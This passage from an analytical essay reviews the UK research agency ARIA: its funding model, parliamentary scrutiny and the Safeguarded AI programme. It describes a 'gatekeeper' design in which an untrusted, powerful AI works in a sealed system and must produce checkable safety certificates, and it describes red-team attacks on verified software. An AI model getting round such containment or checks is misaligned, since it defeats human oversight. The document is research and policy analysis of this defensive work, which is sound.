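DARPA can at least try to hand a result to the Air Force. ARIA instead pays outside organizations, called Activation Partners, to help researchers start companies, build prototypes and find investors. The first nine partners included Google DeepMind, which takes no money. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives some early results. The investment firm Fifty Years had supported 86 scientists and engineers, who started 26 companies and raised over £7.5 million, roughly £290,000 per company. The engineering firm Amodo Design was helping more than 55 research teams build equipment.

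ARIA also partners with Convergent Research, the nonprofit behind the Lean focused research organization (FRO). Convergent Research received more than 90 proposals for new British FROs, and ARIA chose two to fund, one on brain interfaces and one on protecting ecosystems. Neither concerns verification, but the same arrangement could support it, with a program paying for a new proof tool and an FRO then maintaining it for a few more years.

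The partners can do some of a transition partner's work by introducing a team to customers and investors, but an introduction is worth much less than a buyer with a budget and a problem to solve. Start-ups also suit some kinds of research better than others. A free verified library, for example, could have many users but no obvious way to pay its staff.

### What Parliament and the auditors have asked

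ARIA spent £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, five times as much as the year before but about £32 million less than Parliament had authorized. It defends the gap by saying directors must be free to stop projects and move money. That's reasonable, although slow contracting could also explain the gap.

By then ARIA had 15 approved programs and 86 staff, and its programs supported more than 200 research teams. It reports beating its target of seven new programs by launching eight. But the target also required each program to have met diversity goals while its director was developing it. Only three of the eight met the geographical goal, so at most three could have met the whole target. ARIA calls the shortfalls marginal. It also answered 96% of quarterly project reports within 30 working days. All these figures measure activity, so an agency could do well on them without funding anything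 of value.

The same report lists a new risk among ARIA's top strategic risks that year, which is that it manages its portfolio "too passive[ly]". This is worrying because the agency was built on active management. ARIA has responded with annual reviews of every program.

At the 2025 hearing, the MP Allison Gardner objected that a risky experiment may only just be working after three years, when the money runs out. Gur replied that a successful program could lead to a second and a third. Clifford was stricter, saying that ARIA had failed if nobody else wanted to take over the work after three to five years. This is a good rule for avoiding dependence on one funder, but seL4 would have struggled to meet it, since it was not used in a helicopter until six years after its proof.

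MPs also questioned why more than half of the money went to London and the South East. The following year, London and the East of England, which includes Cambridge, received 59% of new awards by value, and the West Midlands received 1%. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026) puts the share for UK-based teams at more than 80%.

In September 2026 a Lords committee asked Fisher why most Activation Partners were American. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, feared the partners would become "acquisition partners" who helped foreign investors buy the best results. Fisher answered that the partners had to set up British operations and spend ARIA's money in the UK, and that a company's survival mattered more than where its investors lived. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that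 she also conceded that ARIA "still has to prove its existence".

Clifford had resigned two days before that hearing. He had accepted a senior role at the AI company Anthropic and had planned to remain ARIA's chair, and officials had agreed safeguards with him in August. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest. The science minister, McDonald (2026), let Clifford stay until 6 November to allow a handover, but barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime.

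ARIA's board doesn't choose projects, so the direct danger was probably small. But the episode exposes a weakness in the model, which relies on the judgment of a few people with few outside checks, and so depends heavily on those people having no stake in the outcome. A year earlier, Malthouse had asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join a company they had funded. Gur said the policy was still being written.

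### Does the model need a customer?

In 2006, when Congress was considering whether to create ARPA-E, the economist David Mowery cautioned it that DARPA's success depended on a clear mission and on having the military as its single customer. A customer can help by saying which problem matters, trying out a prototype and paying for the first expensive units before a civilian market exists.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that the military is no longer the main buyer of many technologies it needs, such as computers and microprocessors. DARPA has had to influence those markets from a weak position. They conclude that the military's clear mission matters more to DARPA than its role as a customer.

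The reply shows that DARPA now often works without a dominant customer, but not that it works as well without one as with one. Showing that would require comparing its record in fields where the military buys most of the output with its record elsewhere. Stealth aircraft, probably DARPA's best military success, had essentially one buyer. The GAO's finding that demand helped DARPA's programs reach users also supports Mowery's view.

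HACMS complicates his case. The Pentagon was an obvious customer for software that resists attack, but its program offices showed little interest for years. Even an organization with good reason to want a technology seems to help little as a customer unless it actually wants it.

ARIA is an awkward test because the agency as a whole has neither a single customer nor a clear mission. Its purpose, to "unlock scientific and technological breakthroughs that benefit everyone", excludes almost nothing. Gur considers this breadth an asset because it attracts people whose ideas fit no other agency. Azoulay and colleagues would presumably look for the mission in individual programs with measurable goals. If they are right, ARIA's results should depend mainly on how well each program director chooses a goal.

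If Mowery is right, results should depend more on whether a program has a buyer. ARIA's programs offer a useful comparison because they differ in this respect. A program on treating brain disorders can work with the National Health Service, which is already part of a trial of ultrasound for severe depression. A program on forecasting climate tipping points has no equivalent, though insurers may be interested. Verified software falls between the two. The Ministry of Defence and power grid operators could use it, but ARIA doesn't exist to serve them and they have made no general promise to buy it.

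Nobody can make that comparison yet because ARIA began committing large sums only around the start of 2024, and none of its standard-length programs has had time to finish.

### What the ARPA-E studies found

The best evidence on results comes from ARPA-E. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the agency in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) and found no sign that it was failing, but thought it was too early to expect changes in the energy industry. About half of the projects had published papers, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had attracted further funding. The committee was less impressed by the team that helps researchers bring their technology to market, and said ARPA-E should rethink its approach. All four members of the Azoulay team worked on the assessment, two on the committee and two as consultants, so their favorable view of the model isn't independent of the assessment.

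The committee's counts don't show whether another funder would have done better. Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti addressed that in 2018 by comparing ARPA-E's awards with similar ones from the rest of the Energy Department. Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E's awards were more likely to lead to patents, at least as likely to lead to papers, and more likely to lead to both. This fits the claim that the model works well for work that falls between basic and applied research, which the rest of the department keeps sharply apart. But ARPA-E may attract teams that would have patented more anyway.

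*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups from a related government program and other clean-energy start-ups. ARPA-E's companies patented more than every comparison group. The study measured business success by whether companies raised venture capital, survived, and were bought or listed on a stock exchange. On these measures, ARPA-E's companies did better than the rejected applicants but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups.

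With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate business advantage. The lead over rejected applicants may also reflect ARPA-E picking stronger companies. ARPA-E's companies had more inventions but not clearly better businesses, as Mowery's argument would predict for an agency with no customer. The same result would be expected in an industry where a company needs a lot of money to build its first plant, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

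### One success in a thousand

Patents and company survival only indirectly measure what these agencies want, the rare project that changes an industry. Suppose one funded project in a thousand does so. An agency with 200 teams, about as many as ARIA has, would have an 18% chance of at least one such success. If its methods made every project twice as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to 33%. The better agency would still probably have no such success, and the worse one might become famous by luck.

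Clifford told MPs that ARIA should run a program only if that program's success alone would justify the agency's existence. This is sensible for an agency of this kind, but it makes ARIA almost impossible to judge in its first decade.

A long record like DARPA's, which includes the internet, doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows what researchers would have built with the same money from a more conventional funder. Azoulay and colleagues suggest starting with smaller questions. An existing agency could vary its directors' terms, the length of its projects or the frequency of its reviews, and compare the results. It would learn more by assigning these at random than from another history of the ARPANET, but no ARPA agency appears to have tried this.

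None of the outcome studies covers formal verification. ARPA-E has made hundreds of awards, and other Energy Department offices have made similar ones under different rules. DARPA's few verification programs shared so many tools and teams that they are more like one long experiment than five separate ones. The National Science Foundation also funds formal methods, but seldom funds projects as large as rebuilding a helicopter.

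Researchers could still do a modest study of every verification project that DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded over a decade. Five years after each project's funding ended, they would check whether the proof still holds for the current code and whether anyone outside the original team uses it. A proof assistant could do much of the first check.

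## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million program that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted to let powerful AI systems run things like power grids under a mathematical guarantee of safety. By the end of 2025 ARIA had dropped a planned £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget. By May 2026 the program had a new director, and its main application was protecting software from hackers.

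### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple published his thesis for the program in early 2024. He wanted AI to come with numerical safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of the first call for proposals, describes the program's central idea, a "gatekeeper" that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems.

ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, describes how experts in a field, with AI assistants, write a world-model, a mathematical description of the part of the world that matters for the task. The model must include what the experts are unsure about. They also write a safety specification, for example that the chance of a blackout in the next hour must stay below one in a million.

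A more powerful AI, too dangerous to release, then works on the task inside a sealed system. It produces the software that will do the job, called a controller, and a certificate showing that the controller meets the specification in the world-model. If a checker accepts the certificate, the controller can be deployed. A backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over whenever a safety check fails.

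People have to trust the world-model and the specification but not the powerful AI, just as users of Lean don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof.

### A certificate in miniature

Suppose a controller cools a machine that fails if it gets ten degrees above its normal temperature. In the world-model, the temperature rises by one degree each minute with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls by one degree. The certificate is a formula that scores every temperature. The score is 1 at the point of failure and halves with each degree below it, so at the normal temperature it is 1/1,024.

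The checker must confirm that the score never rises on average. A score of s doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, so its expected value a minute later is (1/3)(2s) + (2/3)(s/2) = s. The score is never negative, and it equals 1 if the machine fails. A machine whose score starts at 1/1,024 therefore has at most a 1-in-1,024 chance of ever failing, because a higher chance would by itself raise the average score above its starting value.

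Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. Nobody could write one by hand for a national power grid, but a neural network might learn one, and checking a proposed score is much easier than finding one.

The guarantee depends on the figure of 1/3 being accurate. If the true probability that the temperature rises is 0.4, the chance of failure is about 1.7%, or 18 times as high. If it is 0.5, the machine is certain to fail eventually. In both cases, the certificate is still a correct proof about the model.

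### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Mike Dodds of Galois argued that most software has no specification and often can't have one. He wasn't writing about ARIA, but his argument applies even more strongly to the programme's original plan. A specification for a clinical trial or a power grid has to define harm, and the world-model has to predict when harm will happen. The designers of a ground vehicle in HACMS failed to model even its braking correctly, and braking is much simpler than most of what Dalrymple hoped to model.

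ARIA responds that a model can be useful without being exact. The program's theorists are working on models that "soundly over approximate" a system, which allow everything the real system might do and some things it won't. In the example above, the experts could say only that the temperature rises with a probability of at most 0.4. A score that shrinks by a third for each degree below the failure temperature is then enough to prove that the risk of failure is at most 1.7% for any probability in that range. ARIA also wants monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens.

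This handles small errors well, but not cases where the modelers leave something out entirely, such as an attacker who tampers with the thermometer. Caution can also keep the controller from being deployed, because no useful certificate exists if the experts can't rule out a probability of 1/2.

Another doubt is that even if people could specify safety in the real world, training an AI to provably meet the specification might cost too much to compete with ordinary AI. ARIA raised this objection itself and designed the program's machine-learning work to answer it. It then canceled that work, so ARIA won't test the objection as planned.

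### Three areas and a tight timetable

Dalrymple divided the program into tools, machine learning and applications. The toolmakers would create a language for world-models, specifications and certificates, along with software for using that language. The machine-learning team would adapt leading AI models to write the world-models, controllers and certificates. The application teams would try the results in fields such as energy, transport, health care and supply chains.

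ARIA set aside £18 million for the main machine-learning award and £1 million to help teams prepare for it. That left about £40 million for the tools and the applications.

Under the timetable, the theorists had to finish defining the language by September 2026 and the engineers had to complete the software by about September 2027. ARIA would narrow the applications to between two and four fields in July 2026. The teams in those fields had to deliver working products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

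The product teams would therefore have had three or four months with the finished tools. They could have started on early versions, but if the theorists had been late, the product teams would have had little to show. DARPA avoided this problem in HACMS by starting with a kernel that somebody else had already verified.

### The canceled £18 million award

ARIA wanted a single UK nonprofit to do all the machine-learning work. Companies and universities could help set one up but could not receive the funding themselves. ARIA thought criminals or hostile states might misuse the resulting AI, so it required excellent security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity and society.

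The call for the full award, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened in June 2025. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages, most of which could describe how they would run the organization. They also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders and, ideally, letters from people who would join if the bid won. ARIA had warned that it might choose nobody.

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he stopped the competition. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. He now thought AI companies would soon build much of what the award was for. He told Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The chief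 technology officer asked whether they should just stop the competition immediately.

Dalrymple had not realized that he could. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed on a call. Applications were due on 1 October, so this probably happened in September, when most applicants would have been close to finishing.

### From controlling AI to resisting it

Early in 2026 ARIA also canceled the second phase of the applications work, but it let the existing projects finish and said it might extend a few. The program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the reason. The applications were meant to show a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the possibility that the most dangerous AI would not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong.

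That spring, Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who had led the program for almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as evidence that the agency's programs can continue after their founders step down. This evidence is fairly weak, because Ammann had worked on the program since before it began and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Handing a program to an outside director halfway through would be a harder test.

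The revised thesis, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026.

| Part of the program | Plan in 2025 | Plan from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and software for writing world-models and checking certificates | A broader toolkit, also for software, hardware and scientific models, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one UK nonprofit | Canceled |
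| Applications | Products or pilots in two to four fields, such as energy or health care | £20 million for verified security software, with other fields possibly to follow |

The new plan also defends against AIs whose developers do not agree to use a gatekeeper. Dalrymple had hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the program will try to make society more resilient instead. For example, a verified network gateway should resist an attack by any AI, including one that belongs to a criminal.

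This is a sensible response to many people having powerful models. But it drops the original reason for much of the mathematics, since showing that a gateway rejects a forged message doesn't require a world-model of a power grid. It also does nothing about harm that an AI causes in other ways, such as giving a hospital bad advice.

### Build for six weeks, then attack

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals issued on 20 May, offered £20 million for verified security software. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build it, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent red team at £2–3 million. The work was to start on 1 September and end in November 2027.

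Each blue team works in eight-week sprints. It builds and verifies a component for six weeks, and then the red team attacks the component for a week. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees on a new target with ARIA. The teams usually have two to four people, and each can spend up to £200,000 on computing per sprint. Over seven sprints, that is up to £1.4 million, or roughly half of a team's funding.

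One of ARIA's suggested targets is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections. This software decides which devices can find and reach each other. Under the specification, a device may learn about and reach only what the access policy allows. A team could prove this by showing that it holds at the start and that no later step, such as adding a device, changing a key or withdrawing access, breaks it. The proof would have to cover devices that still hold outdated settings, such as a stolen laptop.

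ARIA lets the team assume that the encrypted connection works and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. If an employee is tricked into approving a criminal's device, the criminal gets in even though the proof is still valid. ARIA explicitly excludes trickery, misconfigured systems and tampering with suppliers from its claims.

### What ARIA took from HACMS

ARIA cites HACMS, including the disputed test on a crewed helicopter, as proof that verified systems can survive serious attacks. Its new call also copies the HACMS cycle of building systems and attacking them. ARIA particularly wants parts that operators can add to old systems without replacing everything, much as HACMS did with its partitions.

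The biggest change is the faster pace, with attacks every eight weeks instead of every 18 months. The red team has one week instead of six, and may face as many as five systems in that week. But it can watch the blue teams work beforehand, and AI has made attackers much faster. ARIA notes that one Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. A red team may well achieve more in one week in 2026 than it could in six weeks in 2014.

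Unlike the HACMS schedule, ARIA's eight-week cycle includes no time for attacking the ordinary software that a verified component would replace. Adding this step would cost little and help show how much the proofs contribute.

Short sprints favor proofs that a team can finish in six weeks. ARIA tries to avoid a series of small, unconnected results by asking for targets that build on each other. A team might first verify the part of a remote-login server that reads incoming messages, then work up to the whole server. This approach suits modular software better than a kernel like seL4, even with AI writing the proofs.

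ARIA has thought more about adoption than DARPA did at the start of HACMS. Teams own the software they build, but if a team takes no steps to sell or deploy it within a year of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to somebody else or require the team to release the software. Teams must publish every specification and proof so that outsiders can inspect their claims. ARIA also promises to introduce teams to operators of critical infrastructure, though the operators don't have to buy anything.

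ARIA's estimate of the possible benefit, at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, is less helpful. ARIA starts from a European Commission figure of £5 trillion for the annual cost of cybercrime and attributes 30–40% of attacks to flaws in code. Proofs would have to protect a large share of the world's software to save close to a trillion pounds a year. Verifying a handful of components could still be worth far more than £20 million if enough people used them.

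### Eight projects so far

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. It describes them only in general terms, as ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In December, ARIA was still promising on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the winners "in the coming months".

Eight awards is more than ARIA planned in its call. If all eight went to blue teams at the lowest advertised amount, they would use up the £20 million and leave nothing for the red team. Yet ARIA is still accepting applications from blue teams. Presumably some awards are smaller than advertised, or ARIA has found more money.

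A team that started on time would have finished its first sprint in late October. ARIA planned a workshop after three sprints, which would put the workshop in early 2027. Until then, there is little to evaluate besides the design.

### What the theorists owe

The tools depend on 22 theory projects, which ARIA lists by name on its *Safeguarded AI* page for that work. By August 2026, seven were closed and 15 were still active. "Closed" could mean that a team had finished or that ARIA had stopped its project. The teams must jointly produce one document, a dissertation-length definition of the modeling languages.

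Getting so many groups to agree on one document is a large job because they come from fields that describe systems differently. An engineer might model a generator with equations that change smoothly over time, while a computer scientist models its control software as a series of distinct steps. The program is relying on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, to connect such models and reason about the result.

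If it works, teams could verify parts separately and combine the proofs. In April 2026, two of the theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on a problem of this kind, combining Lyapunov functions. These are scores, like the one in the cooling example, that engineers use to prove a system stable.

Ammann compares the program's highest ambition to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which led to SQL, the standard language for querying them. The comparison fairly describes what success would mean, but it also suggests that success could take longer than the roughly three and a half years Safeguarded AI lasts, since the first commercial SQL database did not appear until 1979.

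The software was at an early stage in May 2026. Ammann described the part that stores and checks proofs by listing features the program wanted. One was a database that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. Another would give each AI agent its own copy of the data, so that thousands of agents could try different proofs without waiting for each other. ARIA says it is building and testing the toolkit, but its public descriptions mostly cover what the tools should do.

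Six more teams work on social and legal questions, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for that group. A team at the University of Warwick, for example, is studying how to combine people's preferences when they disagree about questions such as whether a 1.7% risk is acceptable. The group was also supposed to test how the machine-learning nonprofit decided what to release, but ARIA's cancellation ended that task before the nonprofit existed.

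### Drugs and business processes

The most visible product of the original applications work is SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, then built a library and mathematical models of how the chains operate and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. ARIA says the team is working with companies to build and test systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

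Eighty interviews is a lot of work to find out what a system should do, but it seems appropriate in a field where nobody had written a specification. SAILS has so far reported models and plans, but no AI system that runs part of a supply chain under a guarantee. The second phase was meant to fund such a system.

Another project, announced in April 2025, concerns AI that manages business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). Its team planned to build probabilistic models of those processes and use PRISM, an existing verification tool, to test AI products against safety benchmarks. Work like this could continue without the gatekeeper or the rest of the program, since a company might still want to know how often its software fails.

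### Was ARIA right to stop?

Later results mostly support Dalrymple's forecast. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced machine-written proofs about real software on a scale that the £18 million nonprofit would have struggled to match. If ARIA had kept to its plan, it would have spent the money during 2026 and 2027 on a small organization trying to keep up with companies that spend far more.

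The forecast is better supported for writing proofs than for the nonprofit's other three tasks, which were turning human knowledge into world-models, reasoning consistently about uncertain events, and training controllers that come with guarantees. Progress on software proofs is weaker evidence of progress on those tasks, and AI companies have less reason to work on them. ARIA could have offered a smaller award for the neglected tasks. Its broader toolkit may cover some of this work, but someone would still have to train the controllers.

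ARIA also dropped its plan to keep the riskiest AI capabilities inside a secure nonprofit with a public-interest board. Dalrymple now hopes AI companies will train their models with the program's open-source tools, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. That could improve verification quickly, but the companies would set the rules.

Stopping the competition was impressive management. A conventional funder would probably have finished it because it had been announced. ARIA only had to discuss the change and decide, without a minister's approval. Stopping before the deadline also spared applicants the interviews and kept ARIA from being tempted to fund the best bid just because it had received bids.

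That speed was hard on the applicants. ARIA had funded a handful of teams for three and a half months from a budget of £1 million, but everyone else who applied had worked unpaid. Applicants had also asked donors for pledges and prospective colleagues for commitments, and had to go back to them with the news. The MIT professors stopped relying on DARPA after it canceled their contracts, and good teams may similarly put less into ARIA's next large competition, or stay away.

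ARIA could have reduced the damage by paying every serious applicant a modest fee. It could also have said in advance what kind of AI progress would make it cancel. It had asked applicants to predict how much general AI progress would improve their results, so it knew the award might become obsolete. By ARIA's account, though, Dalrymple hadn't considered stopping until a colleague suggested it.

The changing goal also makes the program hard to assess. In early 2024, success meant showing that AI could safely do valuable work behind a gatekeeper and persuading the world to adopt the idea. By May 2026, it meant producing "credible proof points" for AI-assisted verification, as well as tools that other people would build on. Each change had a good reason, but a funder that can revise its goal every two years will rarely have to report missing one. The red team's reports could provide a firmer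 test if ARIA publishes them.

The new plan could become obsolete as well. ARIA listed cryptographic libraries and security protocols among its targets in May, and within six months AI companies had announced proofs about both. The eight-week sprints are a reasonable precaution, because a blue team can drop a target as soon as someone else has verified it. The toolmakers don't work in such short cycles, and they are building for AI agents whose abilities in late 2027 nobody can predict well. Those agents may work perfectly well with Lean.

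### Who will maintain the tools

Under the original plan, the toolmakers would hand their code to the machine-learning nonprofit in August or September 2027, and the nonprofit would maintain it. ARIA lost that maintainer when it canceled the award, and it then put the money into expanding the toolkit.

Ammann lists who will maintain the tools among the program's open questions. Someone will have to fix them, write the documentation, settle standards and look after the contributors. Nobody is obliged to take over the tool work, though anyone may, because all of it is open-source or under similarly permissive terms by default.

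A focused research organization like Lean's would be an obvious candidate. At the rate Lean's donors are paying, five engineers would cost about $1.7 million a year, so even a tenth of the £18 million would support them for more than a year. Finding money after that will be harder. Lean had users and a large mathematical library before its organization began, whereas under the old timetable Safeguarded AI's toolkit would have been finished only a few months before the program ended, leaving little time to attract users.
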